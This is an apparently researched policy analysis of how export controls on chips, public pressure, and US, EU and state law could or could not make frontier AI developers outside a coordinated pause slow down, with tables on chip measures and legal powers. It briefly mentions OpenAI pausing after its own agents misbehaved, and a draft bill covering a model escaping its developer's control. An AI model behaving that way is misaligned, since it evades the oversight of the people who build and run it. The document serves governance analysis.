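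Tom's Hardware wrote that an outright ban could be nearly impossible because anyone can download the weights. The closest precedent is strong encryption, which the US classified as a munition in the 1990s and restricted for export. The knowledge still spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had largely abandoned the controls by 2000.

A narrower rule, such as a ban on cloud hosting, could work better. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still succeed at the right chokepoints. Cloud hosting may be one, since few users own enough chips to run Kimi K3. A hosting ban would reduce American demand for models from developers outside the pause, which might make staying out less attractive. It would not stop a foreign attacker with its own chips. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that such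 rules could keep the models from defenders while attackers still have them.

The Chinese government is better placed to act, because it can intervene before its companies publish. In October its commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and possible limits on the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba has since released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models. If Beijing adopts the proposal, it could keep some dangerous Chinese models out of circulation without joining a pause, though the companies could still train them.

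## Whether chip controls can hold non-participants back

Limits on computing power can slow a developer that never agreed to pause. They can be imposed without the consent of the developer or its government, because a handful of companies in the US and allied countries supply the best chips and the machines that make them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the US and China control about 90% of frontier computing power, so a Chinese developer that lost access to American chips could not easily find others in a third country.

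The US restricts exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and since November 2026 it has also restricted the rental of chips in foreign data centres. Cloud companies could also refuse service during a pause. These measures affect different outsiders.

| Measure | Chinese developers | New American entrants | Users of published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | Fewer new American chips, but they keep those they have and can buy Huawei's | No effect | Little effect |
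| Limits on chipmaking equipment | Fewer Chinese-made chips in later years | No effect | No effect |
| Limits on renting abroad | Loss of large clusters in third countries | No effect | Little effect |
| Refusal of cloud service | Loss of whatever they rent from cooperating companies | Training stops, unless they own chips | Harder to run the largest models |

### Cloud companies and new entrants

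A start-up that owns no chips would have to stop training on the day its cloud provider cut it off. No other measure works as quickly. But the start-up could move to another provider, so nearly all large providers would have to take part. Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing and also build their own models, so they would be cutting off competitors. A provider that applied the same written terms to every customer, including its own AI division, would probably face less antitrust risk than a group that agreed to refuse particular companies.

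A pause would give cloud companies a reason not to cooperate. Alaga and Schuett repeat advice that developers should plan other projects for the machines a pause leaves idle. But a participant that rents its machines might give some up instead, leaving the cloud company with spare capacity to sell, perhaps to a developer that was still training.

Refusing cloud service to non-participants cannot constrain a rich entrant with its own data centres, such as Meta. It would also do little to limit the use of published weights, except those of the largest models, because people can run smaller ones on a single machine.

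### Nvidia's H200 and the Chinese market

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it loosened one of the limits in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had normally refused licences for chips like Nvidia's H200. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it decides case by case. The change applies to chips below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP), which reflects a chip's maximum computing power. The H200 has a TPP of about 16,000. BIS kept its presumption against licences for Chinese-owned companies that want the chips outside China.

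Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the US limited H200 shipments to China to half the quantity sold to US customers, required an independent laboratory to test the chips, and collected a 25% tariff. The US approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Far fewer chips reached mainland China than the approvals allowed. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had largely refused delivery, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia nevertheless reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed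 chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to October, about 2% of its revenue according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China*. Those sales may include chips that were still in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and gave no reason.

Beijing was therefore keeping a large amount of computing power from its own companies because it wanted them to use Chinese processors. This makes the H200 a poor test of American controls. Chinese developers might have progressed faster with the chips, but Washington was no longer the main obstacle.

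### Huawei's output and the gap with the US

Huawei makes the leading Chinese alternative to American AI chips. It shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, while American chipmakers lost market share, according to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall article by a former congressman who opposes tighter controls.

That figure is less impressive because Huawei's chips are weaker. Feith (2026), who supports the controls, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith also said that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The H200 has about the same maximum computing power as the H100, so the H200s waiting in Hong Kong probably had more computing power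 than everything Huawei had shipped in China in six months.

Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei can gain customers in China while falling further behind Nvidia overall. Its unit shipments rose by at most 91% in a year, while Nvidia's revenue rose by 103% over a similar period. Anthropic expects Huawei to remain constrained because China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest chip patterns, or make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips.

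Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that the US would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Under Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, China's sector would then progress at about 30% of the American pace. At that speed, a developer seven months behind would need about 23 months to catch up with leaders that had stopped.

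That calculation probably makes controls look too effective. Chinese developers already have less computing power than the American leaders, yet the scores of Moonshot and Zhipu have risen about as fast as the frontier, helped by distillation and by copying published methods. National totals are also a rough guide, because American computing power is split among several rival companies and much of it serves customers. Still, some people in the Chinese industry describe a real shortage. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge".

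### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have also obtained American chips that they could not legally buy at home. Anthropic reports that federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If the charges are true, those servers were worth about as much as Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October.

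The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the generation after the H200, and the US bans its sale to China. The patterns cannot show whether a developer smuggled the chips into China or rented them abroad.

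Chinese companies could rent advanced chips more easily than acquire them. In October 2023, BIS barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not say whether this covered selling the chips' computing power as a service. Demand for AI chips then rose in neighbouring countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

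The US moved against this route on 19 November, when Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says a new rule took effect. BIS (2026) described its purpose as stopping companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

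- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP in total.
- A data centre that already has such chips needs permission before it starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese-owned company.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

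The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the assumptions behind MIRI's draft treaty, 750 H100s could supply the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, in about seven weeks, though actual training is less efficient and would take longer. A current frontier model needs far more computing power, so the rule should hinder the largest training runs without stopping smaller ones.

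The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a Chinese developer might rent just under 750 chips from each of several unconnected companies. This would be awkward for one large training run but adequate for experiments, which use most of an AI company's computing power.

The size of the affected market is uncertain. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, The Vanguard USA reports. That would be roughly five to six times Nvidia's licensed sales to China at the October quarter's rate, although the forecast may include buyers unconnected to China. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips.

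The rule also has legal weaknesses. BIS had previously advised that export law didn't cover selling computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. It now says its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. A court might disagree, which is one reason legislation matters.

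### The three bills in Congress

In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to pass three bills, and Mowshowitz supports them too. In early December all three were part of negotiations over the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets American defence policy. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, reported on 4 December what they would do:

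| Bill | Main effect | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales to China of chips as capable as Blackwell for at least 18 months, and restricts remote access to chips in overseas data centres | The H200 is one generation below Blackwell |
| Match Act | Directs the US to negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment, then to impose controls on foreign companies' sales | Companies may still service restricted machines in China with US permission |
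| Chip Security Act | Requires advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or inventory monitoring | Helps to find diverted chips but does not limit legal sales |

The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours the bills, notes that each passed its House committee with a large bipartisan majority. The AI Overwatch Act was more contentious elsewhere, and Lawfare describes a dispute between Congress and the White House over who should control export policy. As first introduced, the Act would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

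Support for the bills grew in November, when Jensen Huang briefly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with the head of a Singapore company under investigation for export violations. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the bills' sponsors cited the scandal. By 3 December, the last senator whose approval the negotiators needed had agreed to include all three bills in the final package. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have done every year for half a century.

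Chipmakers had called location tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That objection weakened on 30 November, when Nvidia said it would require certain foreign cloud customers to use software that can track where its processors are. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can substitute for enforcement by institutions. Working software would not settle that question, because somebody would still have to investigate missing chips.

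An earlier version of the Match Act would have stopped foreign companies from maintaining the machines that Chinese chip factories already have. That would probably have reduced Huawei's output sooner than any limit on new equipment, because a ban on new machines would take years to affect chip production. Removing the maintenance ban therefore matters more for a pause than removing a limit on new machines would.

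None of the bills would restrain a new American developer. Their effect on Chinese developers would depend on enforcement and on how many chips Huawei could supply.

### How long controls take to work

New export limits leave a developer with the chips it already has. Suppose that a follower needs its computing power to double every six months to keep its usual pace, and that its research speed is proportional to the square root of its computing power. If the US cut off all new chips on the first day of a pause, the follower would have half the computing power it needed after six months and would progress at 71% of its usual pace. After a year, it would have a quarter of what it needed and would progress at 50% of its usual pace.

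The next table applies this to three lengths of pause. It also shows a follower that rents half its computing power and loses the rented half, either at once or after a 90-day grace period, while its own supply keeps growing. Progress is measured in months at the follower's usual pace.

| What the follower loses | Progress in a 6-month pause | In a 12-month pause | In a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
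| Nothing | 6.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| All new chips, from the first day | 5.1 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Its rented half, from the first day | 4.2 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Its rented half, after 90 days | 5.1 | 9.4 | 17.8 |

A total halt in new chips would set the follower back by less than a month during a six-month pause. If it began seven months behind, it would catch up after nine months instead of seven. If it began four months behind, it would catch up only about two weeks later than without the halt. Over two years, the halt would set it back by 11 months.

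These figures assume that controls work perfectly, and they don't account for followers having no new methods from the leaders to copy once the leaders stop. But they suggest that chip export controls would have to be in force well before a short pause begins to protect the leaders' position, so governments cannot wait until a model fails a test to impose them. Cutting off rented computing works faster, but the November rule gives existing data-centre operators 90 days to obtain a licence, which would use up half of a six-month pause.

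### Whether controls help or hinder an agreement

Supporters think chip controls give the US the lead it would need to slow down. Anthropic argues that this lead compounds, because developers with more computing power can run more experiments and discover better methods. It also thinks China is more likely to engage on safety when the US has a large lead. Mowshowitz believes the US has more room to slow down than Amodei suggests, particularly because he doubts that China would advance the frontier far on its own.

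Critics mainly worry that chip controls will push China to become self-sufficient. The Townhall article compares chips with satellites, which Congress put under the same export rules as missiles in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules, and the American industry suffered. Huang argued similarly for selling the H200, saying it would be "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

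The satellite comparison is imperfect, because foreign companies could already build good ones, whereas China cannot yet match the chips it would have to replace. Anthropic also points out that Beijing began its largest chip programmes before the US imposed controls. Beijing's refusal to let in Nvidia's H200 chips is further evidence against the claim that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American suppliers. Critics can reply that Beijing may have refused them because the controls made it wary of relying on those suppliers.

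The two sides are partly arguing about different periods. Controls could slow Chinese developers during a pause in 2027 and still help Huawei become a stronger competitor by the 2030s. The second effect matters less to someone who expects the most dangerous period to come within two years. It matters much more for a treaty meant to last decades, because the US could no longer enforce the treaty through its chip supply if China had a good supply of its own.

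Critics also argue that chip scarcity encourages efficiency, and DeepSeek's memory-saving methods give this some support. But a developer that is behind also helps its rivals when it publishes such methods, so the argument would be stronger if Chinese developers kept them secret.

The effect on diplomacy is harder to judge. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures after the November rule. In Gan's model, though, controls make a treaty easier to keep once both sides have signed. The US could offer to relax controls in return for verified limits on training, but none of the reported provisions of the three bills includes such an offer. The 18-month minimum in the AI Overwatch Act would at least give both governments a date to negotiate around.

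The available figures cannot settle the dispute. The most useful data would be each leading Chinese developer's total computing power, broken down into Huawei chips, licensed American chips, smuggled chips and rented capacity. If most of it were rented, the new rule could slow that developer within months. If most were already Chinese-made, American controls would work mainly through chipmaking equipment and take years. Records of how many working chips Huawei obtains from its factories, before and after any limit on servicing, would show whether the equipment controls were reducing supply or only encouraging substitutes.

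The November rule could also help test whether chip controls hold Chinese developers back. Existing data-centre operators have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and a training run takes perhaps three months, so models trained under the full restriction should start to appear from about May, some six months after the rule. If private tests then showed Chinese developers falling further behind, supporters of the controls would have better evidence than they have today, though Nvidia's halt in H200 shipments and any new action against distillation would make the cause harder to identify.

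## Whether public pressure and government power can reach developers that refuse

Chip controls can slow Chinese developers, but they do nothing to stop an American company that owns its data centres and refuses to pause. Public opinion, or a government with power over the company, might still get it to pause. Both kinds of pressure are harder to apply to a developer abroad.

### How pressure is supposed to work

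The voluntary version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme has no contract or penalty. A developer whose model fails a test says so and stops training, and some of its competitors stop too. A company that keeps training can then no longer say that everyone else is doing the same. It has to explain itself to journalists, politicians, customers and its own staff, and the scheme relies on this being uncomfortable enough to make it stop.

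Public pressure works only if people outside the companies know who has stopped. They can see whether a company has held back a product, but not whether it is training the next one. Evaluators working inside the companies could reveal some of this. However, Mowshowitz thinks the labs' promise of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because the labs have intellectual property to hide. The public may also see little of what evaluators find. METR reported that Anthropic's capability progress had almost doubled in a year, mainly because of its own AI, but according to Diario TI, Anthropic kept much of the evidence secret for commercial reasons.

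Competition law limits how participants in a pause may punish a company that stays out, because agreed consequences for defectors would help to prove an unlawful agreement (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

### The record so far

In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months, and Felstead notes that no lab did. This shows that appeals alone achieve little. The letter did not test Alaga and Schuett's mechanism, which starts when a competitor stops.

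Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators within a day of Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk backed the essay's argument without committing to any policy. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details still needed work. Anthropic's example therefore moved one competitor quickly, but only to adopt a measure that does not slow development.

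Three days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. But he also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He evidently wanted to show that Meta was careful, so the pressure may have affected what he said, if not his plans.

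Other developers conceded even less. Chinese companies and Google kept releasing models. A day before Amodei's November essay, Google said that self-improvement had helped produce the leap in its latest Gemini model, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The companies calling for restraint also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол*, though Constantin adds that it has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Competitors could reasonably point to those releases when asked why they haven't slowed down.

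The clearest success for public pressure in 2026 was against Anthropic. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress, and safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Within four days Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic recruits staff and sells its products partly on its reputation for safety, so accusations of hypocrisy hurt it more than they would a company that never claimed to be cautious.

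Nobody has yet tried the full mechanism. OpenAI paused in September after its own agents misbehaved, and it did not ask other companies to stop. Anthropic's six-week training delay became public on 30 November, too recently to show whether anyone will copy it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the length of the delay also gives competitors a reason not to copy it.

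### Which outsiders feel it

Pressure on developers probably works best through staff. Amodei writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no examples or figures, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead competitors about how much it matters to recruits.

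Staff can also put pressure on developers from inside. Days before Amodei's September essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Rosenbacke and colleagues quote Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and chose to stay, as putting the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Nobody outside the company can say how much such views influenced Amodei, but Anthropic would find the people who hold them hard to replace.

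Pressure through recruitment works between companies that hire from the same pool, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. It has little effect on Chinese developers, which recruit mostly at home and whose engineers complained publicly in September about being asked to slow down. An American start-up hires from the same pool as the large American companies, but it could fill its jobs with researchers who left those companies because they disliked the pause.

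Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. A business that buys a hosted model can cancel its contract, but someone who downloaded Kimi K3 has no contract, and Moonshot might not notice if they stopped using it. Customers may also want the most capable model, which during a pause could come from the company that refused to stop.

Investors mostly push against slowing down. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that financial markets "have priced speed, not risk", and cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. A long pause would be very expensive for a company with such commitments. Investors seem to tolerate a short delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced one, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*. But one day's trading after a volatile first week on the stock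 market is weak evidence. Refusing to slow down did not worry Zhipu's investors either, since the company announced its $5 billion fundraising the day after Amodei's September essay.

Public pressure through the press is also weaker in China, where state newspapers treated the American slowdown as a plot against Chinese industry. A Chinese developer that kept training during a pause could expect praise at home. Only the government in Beijing could easily embarrass it, and in October officials got several companies to hold back just by proposing new export rules.

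Pressure therefore works best on companies that already care about looking responsible, and it is likely to weaken as a pause goes on. Amodei admits that his "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one company prompts others to follow, works better when that company is in the lead. A company that paused long enough to fall behind would lose some of its influence over those that kept going.

### What governments can already stop

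A pause triggered by evaluation results needs to stop training as well as sales, because a dangerous model can cause harm inside the company that built it. None of the main government powers now in force was designed for such a pause.

| Power | Can it stop training? | Can it stop sale or release? | Does it reach foreign developers? | Does it reach small newcomers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No | No | No |
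| US export law, as used against Anthropic in June 2026 | No | Yes, for foreign users | Not for models built abroad | Yes |
| EU AI Act | No express power | Yes, within the EU | Yes, if they offer the model there | Yes, if the model is large enough |
| California and New York laws | No | No | In principle, but hard to enforce | Only in part |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Meta and Nvidia signed even though their heads had argued against a slowdown earlier that month, which shows how little the accord demands on pace. No Chinese or European developer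 signed, and neither did any start-up of Thinking Machines' generation. Reporters and customers might still use the accord to ask companies outside it why they have no auditor.

The US government has shown that it can act much more forcefully. Its June export order kept Anthropic's most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, but did not stop Anthropic from training. The order worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights private, and would have achieved little against a company that had already published them.

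### The EU's powers

The EU has the widest legal reach over outsiders. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there whom officials can deal with. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

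The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some documentation requirements, but only if their models are not in this category. Kimi K3 is therefore subject to the full rules if it passes the threshold and Moonshot offers it in the EU.

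If a developer does not comply with the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These orders apply to the European market. The Act excludes research and development on a model before its release, and it largely does not cover models that a company uses only internally. A lab could therefore train a model that failed a test and use it internally to help build the next one, without offering anything in Europe that the Commission could withdraw.

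Open weights also weaken the sanction, because a recall order cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. A foreign developer can also exclude Europe in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that builds such a model into a product then takes on the developer's duties. This might keep the model out of European products, but the developer would lose only European sales.

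The EU could help a coordinated pause even without stopping any developer. A Chinese developer that wants European customers has to test its models and report serious incidents, even if it rejects every agreement with American companies. Officials would then know something about the dangers of its models, which participants in a pause would otherwise have to guess.

### State laws and the $500 million line

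American states have passed transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped pass both, along with SB 315 in Illinois.

California's law covers developers that have used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, but its heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same revenue figure. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a frontier model and still avoid those duties, because investment is not revenue. In California it would still have to publish a shorter report about the model and disclose critical incidents.

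These laws don't let either state block a training run or a release. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. A foreign developer that sells in California may fall within the law, though the state could struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office.

Disclosure can still add to public pressure if the documents are honest. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another, its scaling policy, "for real". He doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

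### The five principles in Amodei's November essay

Amodei's November proposals would give regulators the power that existing laws lack. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he had asked for a government power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models, in the way that the Federal Aviation Administration can keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. By November he wanted regulators to be able to stop training too. Diario TI gives a full account of his five principles:

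1. Risk assessments. A company would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time it started training the model or using it internally, as well as at release. It would also report serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would check models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
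3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to do.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. A company could not use a much more capable model to develop later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Pacing. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

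The second and fifth principles come close to an evaluation-triggered pause, since a regulator would stop a particular model based on its test results. They do not require other developers of similar models to stop as well. Under the fifth principle, though, a regulator could apply the same threshold to every company it covered, and any company that reached it without adequate safeguards would have to wait. Felstead argues that such a law would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring.

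Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, and he would leave companies liable for the harm they cause. He wants the rules to be mandatory, as they are for aircraft and medicines, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. He considers voluntary measures, including Anthropic's own, insufficient. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, far less than the wait he wants in law.

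OpenAI published a proposal on the same day. Diario TI notes that the proposal relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. It would therefore be hard to apply to a domestic company that refused, a problem Amodei's proposal would avoid if Congress enacted it and the regulator enforced it.

### What the principles would mean abroad

An American regulator could inspect a lab in San Francisco and order it to stop, but it could not do this to DeepSeek in Hangzhou. At most it could keep a foreign model off the American market, which would not stop the developer from training models or publishing weights. Amodei argues that the rules should be compulsory because one careless company is enough to endanger people, and this reasoning applies equally to companies that American law cannot reach.

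He answers this by pairing the rules with chip controls, which slow careful and careless foreign developers equally and impose no safety rules on either.

The principles would also use up some of the American lead. If two successive models each triggered a 90-day wait that stopped all work on the next model, the leaders would lose six months of an average seven-month lead over Chinese developers. The actual loss would be much smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models, and Chinese developers might also slow down with less to copy. But the loss would grow with every new generation of models. Diario TI reports that Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months at times, which would allow more waiting.

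### What the principles would mean for newcomers

Amodei would exempt smaller companies, so a regulator would need a way to tell them apart from frontier ones. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June proposal would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a start-up that develops such a model, has no sales and spends $2 billion a year on research, while California's main duties would not.

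David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that Anthropic's lobbyists are asking Congress for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that this is about one-hundredth of the computing power behind the leading models, and that Sacks argues smaller firms would struggle with costs that large ones could absorb. The Korean site OhmyNews also quotes him as saying that a start-up adapting an open-weight model of that size would presumably take on all the same duties.

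A start-up could reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. On the assumptions behind MIRI's draft treaty, 750 H100 chips could do that much training in about five months, and they would cost roughly $23 million at 2025 prices. But Sacks's example holds only if the threshold is the law's only test. If the law kept Anthropic's money test, a small start-up would be exempt however large the model it had adapted. His "presumably" suggests that he was inferring this part.

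A much higher threshold, meant to leave small companies alone, could miss the outsider most likely to catch up during a pause, because followers need less computing power than leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that ratio, if a leader trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, a follower would need about 9 × 10^25 to do equally well. That is above the EU's threshold but below California's, and far below the 10^27 that OhmyNews' columnist considers sufficient. A regulator could still catch such a developer by also looking at what its models can do.

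This is a reason to prefer Amodei's fifth principle, which uses capability thresholds instead of caps on computing power. But until a regulator set those thresholds, a start-up raising money could not know whether its next model would subject it to the rules.

### The distance between the essay and the bill

The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October was much weaker than the proposals in the essay that followed. It would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or badly injuring over 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA reports that evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about such a risk. The department would then have to ask a federal judge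 in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

A failed capability test would often not meet that standard, because it might show that a model could help someone make a pathogen without showing that anybody was about to make one. An evaluation-triggered pause is meant to begin at that earlier point.

Anthropic's spokesperson defended the company's draft bill as letting the government block or deter dangerous deployments. Critics compare it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the summer. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also thought it weaker, but found it "pretty reasonable" and more than other labs had offered.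 After Amodei's November essay, Bullock said that Anthropic was lobbying for minimal oversight, whatever Amodei wrote.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws, while the essay says states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the October backlash, or the essay may describe an ideal its lobbyists do not expect to achieve. The revised bill will be better evidence than either guess.

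Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of stricter rules, but Trump, who has rejected calls for a slowdown, would have to sign them or Congress would have to override his veto. Until a law passes, a large American developer that refuses to pause faces little more than criticism unless the administration acts against it, as it did against Anthropic in June.
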